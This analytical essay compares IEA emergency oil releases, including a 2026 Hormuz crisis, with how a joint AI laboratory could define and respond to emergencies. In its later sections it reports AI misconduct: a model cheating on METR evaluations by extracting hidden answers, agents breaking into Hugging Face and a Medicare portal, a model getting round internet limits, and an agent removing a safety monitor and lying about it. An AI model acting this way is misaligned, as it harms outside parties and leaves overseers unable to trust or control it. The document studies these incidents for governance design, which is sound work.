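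Agreement about the purpose of a release also mattered. In 2005 members wanted to show solidarity with a country struck by disaster, and in March 2022 with one that had been attacked. In 2011 some members doubted that there was an emergency. Five cases are too few to show which of the two influences is stronger, and both favoured speed in the two fast decisions.

The 2011 case is the most worrying for an AI laboratory. A board that can vote within an hour may still lose days if its members disagree about whether an incident is serious or hope that the staff will fix it first.

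## The 2026 release after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the start of a war that almost completely closed the Strait of Hormuz, IEA members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil. It was their sixth and largest stock release, more than twice the volume they had offered in 2022. No earlier disruption had taken as much oil off the market. Governments decided quickly but took much longer to deliver the oil, and in October they held two more meetings to speed up the deliveries they had promised in March.

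The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran then attacked tankers and energy facilities around the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Ship transits fell from an average of 129 a day in February to between three and six a day from 3 to 7 March, according to UN figures cited by Riviera, a shipping publication. By 11 March, exports through the strait had fallen below 10 per cent of their pre-war level, according to the IEA.

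### Five days from "no oil shortage" to a release

Executive Director Fatih Birol at first saw no need for a release. "There is plenty of oil, we have no oil shortage," he told reporters in Brussels on 6 March, according to Dawn. He had spoken to member governments, and Argus Media quotes him as saying there were no plans for a collective action "at this stage". He called the closure a temporary, logistical disruption.

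This view was reasonable because, before the war, the IEA had expected supply to exceed demand by 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026. World stocks in January were at their highest since February 2021, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). The agency had warned that a long closure could turn the surplus into a deficit, but nobody knew how long the closure would last.

The closure soon began to stop production as well as shipping, because Gulf producers that could not export their oil filled their storage tanks and had to shut down wells. On 9 March a European Commission spokesperson was still "far less concerned" about supply than about high prices, according to Bernama's *EU Sees No Immediate Oil Supply Risk* (2026). On 10 March Birol met the G7 energy ministers and told them that producers had cut a substantial amount of output. They discussed a stock release, as he recounts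 in a *Statement by IEA Executive Director Fatih Birol*. He also convened an extraordinary meeting of all member governments that day, and they agreed on the release on 11 March.

Governments agreed to the release on 11 March, eleven days after the war began. The treaty allows eight days for confirmation, counted from the secretariat's finding. A finding on 3 March, when traffic had already collapsed, would have led to confirmation by 11 March at the latest, and a finding on 9 March to confirmation by 17 March. The treaty route would therefore have been clearly faster only if the secretariat had recognised the emergency in the first days of the war, or if officials had acted well before their deadlines.

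Most of the eleven days went on deciding whether there was an emergency, and a quicker vote would not have shortened them.

### Whose proposal it was

Birol convened the governments, and CGTN (2026) reports that the IEA recommended releasing 400 million barrels. Germany and Austria said they were acting at the agency's request, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But in the US Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said members had agreed to "President Trump's request to lower energy prices".

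Both accounts could be true. Storrow (2026) reports in *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis* that Wright was in regular contact with Birol. The United States supplied more than 40 per cent of the 400 million barrels, so no director could sensibly have proposed that volume without first finding out whether Washington would agree. The United States was also a difficult member. About ten days before the war, Wright had threatened to pull the United States out of the IEA over its climate work, and the country had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025.

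The American government and the IEA also gave different reasons for the release. Wright spoke of lowering prices, and the IEA of disrupted supply. A similar difference in 2011 led critics to doubt that there was an emergency. The difference mattered less in March 2026, because a great deal of oil was undeniably missing.

### Whether the loss reached 7 per cent

It is unclear whether the secretariat made a finding under Article 19. The IEA did not mention one when it announced the release or when it published each country's contribution the following week. There is also no public sign of the compulsory cuts that would have followed a finding, or of a vote to stop them.

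On 20 March the IEA published *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026), which lists ten ways for governments, businesses and households to use less oil. The IEA would hardly have presented these as options if its members had already been under a treaty obligation to make large savings. The secretariat therefore probably made no finding that would have triggered such an obligation, though no official statement seems to confirm this.

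To judge whether the loss was large enough to justify a finding, members' own loss has to be estimated, because the IEA's public figures describe the loss to the world. If members consume 45 million barrels a day and their supplies matched their consumption before the war, the treaty trigger is a loss of 3.15 million barrels a day. Storrow puts the flow through the strait at about a fifth of world supply, so a flow of about 20 million barrels a day implies a world supply of about 100 million.

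The simplest method, given in the IEA's emergency manual as it stood in 1994, reduces members' expected supplies in proportion to the net world loss. The result depends on what counts as the loss. The figures below are in millions of barrels a day.

| What the estimate counts | World loss | Members' loss | Share of members' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fall in flows through the strait | 17.3 | 7.8 | 17.3 per cent |
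| The cut in Gulf production by 20 March | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10 per cent |
| The same cut, minus the surplus forecast before the war | 6.3 | 2.8 | 6.3 per cent |
| The same cut, minus the stock release at its May rate, if members kept all that oil | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 per cent |

The first estimate is too high because some of the oil left by another route. Saudi Arabia sent more crude through a pipeline to the Red Sea and raised exports through the port of Yanbu from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million by early June, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The production cut is a better measure of the loss, and it was well above the trigger.

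The third estimate deducts the expected oil surplus. That is defensible, but China had been storing much of the surplus, so members may not have been able to buy much of it. The last estimate deducts the stock release, in line with the Board's 1995 decision.

All four estimates assume that IEA members lose the same proportion of their oil as everyone else. But most of the oil that passed through the strait went to Asia, where two of the large buyers, China and India, are not members. Counted by destination, members' losses would have reached the trigger if more than about 18 per cent of the missing 17.3 million barrels a day had been bound for them. That is plausible, because Japan and South Korea are members and buy much of their oil from the Gulf.

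But buyers can also redirect cargoes. Between February and May China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day, more than the entire loss needed to reach the trigger. Every cargo China did not buy was available to other buyers, including IEA members. An analyst would have to trace a large part of the world's oil trade to find out how much of this oil the members received.

Members' loss probably exceeded 7 per cent before the stock release and fell below that level with the release included. The published figures are not enough to establish this, and the secretariat had even less information in early March, when it would have had to guess how long the strait would stay closed. If the estimate is right, the release made the treaty's cuts unnecessary, as the Board had intended in 1995, and the treaty trigger went unused in a crisis larger than the one that led governments to write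 it. The IEA considers the loss larger than in 1973 or any disruption since.

### Approval took days, delivery took months

Members had submitted national plans by 15 March. The IEA (2026) said that countries in Asia and Oceania would make their stocks available immediately, and that countries in the Americas and Europe would do so from the end of March. Birol said that oil was already flowing in Asia on 16 March, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο IEA θα μπορούσαν να διαθέσουν πάνω από 1,4 εκατ. βαρέλια*, a Greek news article. The Board met to review the action on 18 March, after it had begun.

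The next day the IEA (2026) published a table of contributions totalling 426 million barrels. About 398 million was oil from stocks, and the other 28 million was extra production from Canada and Mexico. The United States promised 172.2 million barrels, Japan 79.8 million, South Korea 22.5 million and Germany 19.5 million. The table lists all 32 members except Slovakia and Switzerland.

The contributions did not follow oil consumption closely. The treaty's 100 consumption votes are a rough guide to how much oil each country uses. Japan has 14 of them but promised almost 19 per cent of the total, while Germany has 7 and promised less than 5 per cent. The difference makes sense, because Japan had large stocks and stood to lose more from a shortage in Asia, and it shows that governments still settle much of the division case by case.

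In May the release was adding 2.5 million barrels a day to the market. Deliveries later slowed down.

| Date | Total released (millions of barrels) |
|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | About 290 |
| 2 October | About 325 |
| 15 October | About 330 |
| Early November | 349 |
| End of February 2027 (expected) | About 420 |

The summer figure comes from Birol's *IEA Executive Director statement on oil markets*, and the last two come from a summary of a November IEA report by Boursorama, a French financial website. Members therefore delivered nearly three quarters of the headline 400 million barrels by the summer and expected the rest to take until the following winter.

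The United States, the largest contributor, fell well behind its own timetable. In March the US Department of Energy expected to deliver its 172 million barrels in about 120 days, or by mid-July. But by early October the American reserve had fallen only from about 415 million to 284 million barrels, and remaining deliveries could take it to 243 million, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market*. These figures suggest that about 41 million barrels were still undelivered nearly three months after the expected date.

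By mid-October, Spain had delivered only 3.7 million of its promised 11.5 million barrels, according to *Mezinárodní energetická agentura urychlí uvolnění nouzových zásob ropy* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Spain then announced another 4.4 million barrels for October.

Some of the delay may have been deliberate. In June the United States and Iran agreed to reopen the strait, exports began to recover and prices fell, so governments had less reason to hurry. When fighting escalated again in the summer, a government that had kept back part of its contribution had more oil left for the next shortage, though it had failed to deliver what it promised for the first one.

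Even at full speed, the release could not have replaced the missing oil. The May rate of 2.5 million barrels a day was about a seventh of the fall in flows through the strait, and less than China's reduction in crude imports. The price of North Sea crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, about four weeks after governments voted unanimously to release stocks. It might have gone higher without the release, but traders clearly did not think the vote had ended the crisis.

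### The October acceleration

By October, crude exports from the Middle East had recovered considerably, but diesel was scarce. The war had damaged refineries in the Gulf, and Ukrainian attacks had damaged refineries in Russia. The treaty trigger would be a poor guide to this kind of shortage because it adds all oil together, and a country with plenty of crude could still run short of diesel.

President Donald Trump threatened to ban exports of American diesel unless European governments put more of the fuel on the market. G7 leaders met by video on 2 October, with Birol taking part, and agreed to release 100 million barrels through the IEA over four months. They promised to release a substantial amount of diesel within the first 20 days and not to restrict energy exports to one another.

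EU countries discussed the plan among themselves on the morning of 7 October, and the IEA's Governing Board held an informal meeting at 1 p.m., according to Abnett's *IEA to meet Wednesday over proposed release of oil, diesel stocks* (2026). IEA members supported delivering the oil promised in March faster and prioritising diesel "to the extent possible", in the words of a statement quoted in Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026).

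Birol then wrote to governments before the Board's meeting on 15 October. He asked every member, including those that had already kept their promises, to consider releasing more diesel and to say how much and when, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. At the meeting, members agreed to speed up the remaining deliveries, about 100 million barrels, and to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel quickly. The United States had told the others that their plans were not enough to bring down fuel prices, iDNES.cz reports, citing Bloomberg.

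In October, Washington and then the G7 took the initiative. Birol could brief the leaders, convene the members and urge them to do more, but the G7 had reached the main agreement before the Board met. All seven G7 countries belong to the IEA, and they had promised about 334 million of the 426 million barrels in the March table, or 78 per cent. Once they had agreed, the other 25 members had little influence over the total.

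The G7 also asked the IEA to monitor the release. The secretariat would report to the G7 leaders as well as to the Governing Board, according to UA.News' *IEA members to accelerate release of 100 million barrels of oil*. Under the treaty, the staff answer to the agency's own organs, which do not include the G7. The main owners of a joint AI laboratory could similarly bypass its board by agreeing among themselves how to handle a crisis and instructing the director without the other owners' involvement.

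### New oil or faster delivery

Governments and the press disagreed about whether the G7 had promised additional oil. Yeni Şafak's *IEA chief says over 80% of emergency oil stocks already released* described the 100 million barrels as additional. Analysts at the bank JPMorgan thought the announcement mostly brought forward oil that members had already pledged. Germany's economy ministry said it would take part in releasing "the volume already determined by the IEA in March", and other EU countries took the same view.

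The wording of the G7 agreement supports them, because the leaders promised to finish what they had already committed to. According to The Tribune's *IEA says 325 million oil barrels released out of 400 originally pledged*, the leaders wrote that "we will implement our commitments" with a coordinated release, taking into account what countries had already done.

How much of the 100 million barrel release was new oil depends on which total is used for the original release. Members had already released about 325 million barrels. With a total of 400 million, 75 million remained, so 25 million barrels of the new release would be additional. The contributions in the March table came to 426 million, however, which left 101 million, enough to cover the new release without any additional oil.

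The difference depends partly on whether the 325 million includes Canada's and Mexico's extra production, which the IEA did not make clear in its October statements. On 15 October the agency said the total would exceed 400 million barrels because some countries had released more than they had announced and others intended to. Its November forecast of about 420 million is 20 million above the headline pledge, so at most about a fifth of the 100 million barrels was new, and JPMorgan's reading was broadly right.

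Members also expected to take longer than the G7 had promised. The G7 had promised 100 million barrels in four months, but members planned to release about 95 million in nearly five, from 2 October to the end of February 2027. The G7's 20-day period for a substantial diesel release ended on 22 October, but about 15 million barrels of diesel were still to come in November, almost all from public stocks in France and Germany.

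The crisis was not over. In November the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* included two scenarios in which the crisis continues, according to UA.News' *IEA warns of biggest threat to energy security*.

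## Whether AI emergencies can be defined in advance

The case against emergency powers for the director of a joint AI laboratory has four steps.

1. The board can define the emergencies that matter beforehand, in terms that staff can measure.
2. Staff can detect such an emergency, and the board can decide whatever its standing orders leave open, before the harm becomes hard to undo.
3. Members will approve the response, and staff will carry it out.
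4. The director therefore needs no power to act alone.

The first premise has to hold for every emergency that matters. If the board overlooks one that could do serious harm overnight, staff must either act without the board's authority or wait for it to meet. AI companies have been writing such definitions since 2023. They can describe some events clearly enough for a computer to respond, but their thresholds for dangerous capabilities have come to depend on expert judgement.

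### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on a measured quantity, a named event or somebody's judgement. The oil system has examples of each, and so could an AI laboratory. (An agent, in the table, is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.)

| Kind of trigger | Oil | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Members lose 7 per cent of their consumption | A model scores above a set limit on a test of hacking ability |
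| Named event | War breaks out in the Gulf, as in the plan of January 1991 | An agent reaches computers outside its authorised scope |
| Judgement | Governments consider a disruption serious | The safety team concludes that a model may be dangerous |

A board can write a standing order that depends on someone's judgement. For example, it could tell staff to stop training a model whenever the safety team thinks the model might be able to attack a power grid. The director would have no say, but the safety team would gain much of the discretion that the board had refused the director. The IEA's secretariat has similar discretion when it decides whether a loss "can reasonably be expected". A trigger that depends on judgement therefore satisfies the first premise only weakly, because the board has decided who will recognise the emergency but has not defined the emergency itself.

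### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sets two levels of dangerous capability in its *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. At the Critical level, it must also do so during development.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the High level vague and thought the Critical level sounded extremely high.

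On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It based this on several days of internal tests and on expert opinion.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This result was inconclusive because the model might have seen material about those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

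OpenAI weighed several kinds of evidence against a description in words, much as IEA governments do when they decide whether a disruption is serious. None of the test scores was a trigger, because the company had not promised to act at 80 or 100 per cent on any test. A perfect score on an old test turned out to be weaker evidence than a few successful attacks that experts had examined.

The 25-day gap between the two announcements did less harm than it might have because OpenAI acted before it was certain of the danger. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. In practice, the trigger was a safety assessment that the company could no longer rule out the danger. This is a much lower bar than the treaty's "reasonably be expected" standard, and a sensible one if the first response is a pause the company can reverse.

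Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must make another judgement about whether its safeguards are good enough, whereas the oil treaty fixes the response in advance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the declaration, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. In November it gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

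Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. It is reasonable to revise a rule when the first real case exposes its faults, but a trigger doesn't bind people very tightly if they can rewrite it just as it begins to apply. A joint laboratory would want its board, not its director, to control such changes.

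### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, and to pause development and release if it could not introduce them in time.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delays in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will delay until it does at least as well. Anthropic may pause at other times but has not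 promised to. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments.

Only one of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change bears on the first premise. The other is its argument that a careful company that stops alone may let less careful ones set the pace. This problem concerns willingness to act, which belongs to the third premise, and it would largely disappear for a laboratory with no rivals, such as the consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed.

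The other reason would remain. Anthropic (2026) found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because models clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it. In biology, its main example, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, either, since a person who wants to make a weapon also has to succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

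An earlier change, from October 2024, is even more relevant to standing orders. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was still well below each threshold. Its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand had become impractical. The board of a joint laboratory would face the same problem. It could approve a specific test, which staff might have good reason to replace within two months, or it could approve only the aim and let staff choose the test, which would give them control over when the trigger applied.

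Even a numerical threshold can be unclear. Anthropic set one for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. It reworded this in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). If researchers work twice as fast but still have to wait for the same computers, progress may speed up by much less. In February 2026, Anthropic had admitted that ruling out an older version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

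As these assessments become more subjective, it matters more who makes them. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board usually learns of the decision afterwards, and its approval is required only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. A joint laboratory that copied this arrangement would give the judgement back to its director.

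### One model with three scores

Despite the companies' experience, a better measure might still work. One of the best-known measures of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR gives a model a range of software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

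In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that came before Astra, on more than 100 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the test result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

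A model's measured horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and it solves 6 honestly, fails 6 and cheats on 8. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent (6 of 20) and the horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the testers discard the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50 per cent (6 of 12) and the horizon is about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent (14 of 20) and the horizon is longer than 20 hours.

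Suppose the board of an AI laboratory had ordered staff to stop work on any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. Under METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, that order would have had the following results.

| How the testers count cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Does the 40-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
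| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The board could decide in advance how to count cheating. METR's standard practice is to count it as failure, and under that rule the trigger would not fire, although the confidence interval still reaches 40 hours. But a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a lower score under this rule, so bad behaviour could keep it below the trigger. The rule also works only if testers notice the cheating. In the invented example, if they missed 4 of the 8 cheating attempts and counted them as successes, the success rate would rise from 30 to 50 per cent.

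METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

Estimates of oil losses have a similar weakness, and those for the 2026 crisis fell on both sides of the treaty trigger. But the highest was about four times the lowest, whereas METR's highest figure is more than twenty times its lowest. A barrel was also the same amount of oil in 1974 as in 2026, while tests of AI become less reliable as models improve. METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably, yet a board would probably want its trigger near the top of any scale, where the most dangerous models are.

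### A limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, perplexity, on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI systems.

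Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. OpenAI puts the older GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and the company expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37 per cent, and 0.70 means 50 per cent.

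A limit of 0.70 would be easier to apply than OpenAI's Critical level. Staff could calculate the figure repeatedly during training and watch it approach the limit, and there would be no task for the model to cheat on, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses. Developers use different texts for the calculation (OpenAI's come from its own internal code), and the figure doesn't correspond directly to any task. A model can also become more capable by reasoning longer before it answers, which leaves its perplexity unchanged. A laboratory could therefore stay above 0.70 and still produce the abilities the limit was meant to hold back.

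The quantities that are easiest to measure seem to be the least directly related to the danger. For example, some legal thresholds, like those that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to, depend on the amount of computing that goes into a model. Staff can count this fairly precisely, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

### Triggers that need no scale

Someone who favours triggers could accept all this and base them on events instead. For example, it takes no scoring rule to recognise that a model which should be offline has reached the internet. OpenAI already has such a trigger. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if its monitors detect that one has gone online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article.

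An event trigger can also catch failures that nobody foresaw in detail. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article from IT之家. A board could have written a rule that covered this failure without knowing about the fault, because a rule against reaching the internet applies however the model does it.

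An agent's "authorised scope" is harder to define. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden answer to a test, it broke the rules of the task, but it could have done so without contacting any outside computer. A trigger based on network traffic could miss this kind of behaviour. A broader trigger, for any forbidden act, would have stopped METR's evaluation repeatedly. The board could limit the trigger to connections not on an approved list, which would make it precise but leave misconduct inside the approved systems to somebody's judgement.

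An event trigger also works only if someone detects the event. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later (Fortune, 2026), so even a perfectly worded standing order would have had no effect during that week.

A precautionary rule reduces this problem. Staff could treat a loss of monitoring as an emergency and halt an agent as soon as its monitor stops reporting, without waiting for evidence of harm. Such a loss is realistic, since OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, as The Vanguard USA notes.

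### What false alarms cost

Precaution means accepting false alarms. Suppose that a pause loses one day of work and would prevent a real incident from doing damage equal to 200 days of work. The pause is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1 in 200. For an eleven-day pause, like the one OpenAI imposed after the September incident, the chance would have to be above 5.5 per cent.

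The response a trigger can justify also depends on how many false alarms it produces. If a monitor checks a million agent sessions a month and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it produces 100 false alarms. Stopping the whole laboratory for two hours for each one would take up 200 hours, more than a quarter of the month. Stopping only the flagged session would disrupt little work. The board could therefore approve a sensitive trigger for a small response and require stronger evidence for a large one.

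OpenAI accepted this trade-off when it released Astra. The company expects its monitors to interrupt some legitimate work, and some users can review a paused task and let it continue. According to Constantin, its new monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing it needs.

A precautionary trigger for dangerous capabilities works differently, because doubt about the danger may never go away. Anthropic can no longer show that its models pose a low biological risk, so a rule to stop work whenever it cannot rule out the danger would keep the laboratory closed. Anthropic instead applied stronger safeguards and left them in place. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly applies safety measures before its models reach the relevant thresholds. This approach handles vague thresholds well because, if the safeguards are already running, nobody has to identify the exact day a model became dangerous,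 and the director has no sudden decision to make about it.

### Which emergencies remain

Event triggers and precaution cover a useful group of emergencies. A board could write standing orders for when a model gets onto the internet, an agent contacts a forbidden computer, a monitor stops working, or staff can't explain a transfer of a large part of a model's files. In each case staff can observe the event, and the first response is a small, reversible stop.

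Other emergencies would produce no event that a monitor could recognise. An agent with permission to edit training code could insert a subtle flaw without leaving its authorised scope. A model could also learn to hide its misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, because that model might simply have learned to evade detection. Rules that depend on measurement tend to omit such dangers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant to its framework only if the risk is measurable and other criteria are met.

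In some emergencies, stopping a model can itself be dangerous. If hospitals relied on the laboratory's model, shutting it down after a suspected break-in could hurt patients, while leaving it running could help the intruder. Other emergencies might require the laboratory to deploy a model. Suppose another developer's AI is attacking electricity networks, and the joint laboratory has a model that could find the networks' flaws before the attacker does. Lending that model to the network operators might prevent great damage, but it would also give them a dangerous tool. A precautionary stop would not help in this case, and the board could hardly specify in advance which operators should get the model, or with what limits.

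The board could try to cover unforeseen emergencies with a general order to stop anything that looks seriously wrong, but someone at the laboratory would have to decide what looks seriously wrong.

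## Whether a fast board leaves anything for an AI laboratory's director to decide alone

A board that can meet within an hour may still be too late, because it can respond only to what somebody has reported. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI learned what its agents had done a week later in one case and up to eight weeks later in the other. In a third incident, in September, staff saw the alert in time but were unsure whether to stop the model.

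The case against emergency powers depends on the response coming in time and staff carrying it out. A slow vote was not the problem in any of the three incidents. But OpenAI's staff stopped models without waiting for a board, and a joint laboratory would need someone who could do the same.

### Detection, decision and execution

A faster board shortens only the decision, which is the second of three stages in handling an emergency. Detection comes first and lasts until someone recognises what is happening. The decision then lasts until someone with authority orders a response, and execution lasts until that response takes effect.

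| Incident in 2026 | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | The same day | First measures on 20 July; OpenAI shut down the last known version of the model family on 29 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | Officials took the portal offline on 15 September |
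| A model in training gets round its internet restrictions, 20 September | A reviewer acknowledged an alert during the run | Staff were unsure whether to stop the run | Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement; a wider pause followed by 25 September |

Hugging Face caught and contained the July attack itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, after an alert the day before, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

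By then the attack had been over for a week. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, that about 700 agents took part and that the attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. They could not explain why so many runs ended together, but OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. An earlier halt would still have protected OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained further access on 19 July.

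OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. On 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the staff on call traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a test of hacking ability, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI took a compromised system offline, and it resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

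OpenAI could have stopped its own tests on any of those days without a board vote. The people who investigated the June alert knew that agents were passing messages to one another, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know this or did not see why it mattered. Without that information, a joint laboratory's director with full power to halt would have been in the same position as those leaders, and so would its board.

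The Medicare breach took much longer to discover. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which gives the date in Australian time, 19 June. For up to eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to decide. Such late discoveries seem to have been common, since OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

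After recording the breach internally, OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government.

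Some of those 29 days may have been spent checking the facts, but a standing order could have removed most of the delay, for example by requiring staff to telephone an affected government within 24 hours of confirming a breach. That would not require a board meeting or a director with special powers.

On 20 September, the problem was deciding whether to stop the training run and then stopping it. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Staff ended it by hand after about two and a half hours. A board that needed three hours to meet would have met too late to help, and if only the board could have stopped the run, the incident would have lasted longer.

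OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Condon (2026) reported this wider pause in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* on 26 September, the day after the company announced it. Training resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at eleven days, which fits a count from the incident. A board could easily have decided on the wider pause, because staff had already stopped the run that caused the alarm.

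Execution was also slow in July. OpenAI's staff took their first containment measures within hours on 20 July, but they did not finish shutting down all known work with the models involved until 23 July, and they found another version six days later. The company is now building tools to halt a given type of test everywhere at once. Without such tools, even an immediate order to stop may take days to carry out.

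OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, a board that can decide within three hours would have had ample time to act, as would a director or the staff on duty. This is the best evidence that a fast board can be fast enough, but it is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight.

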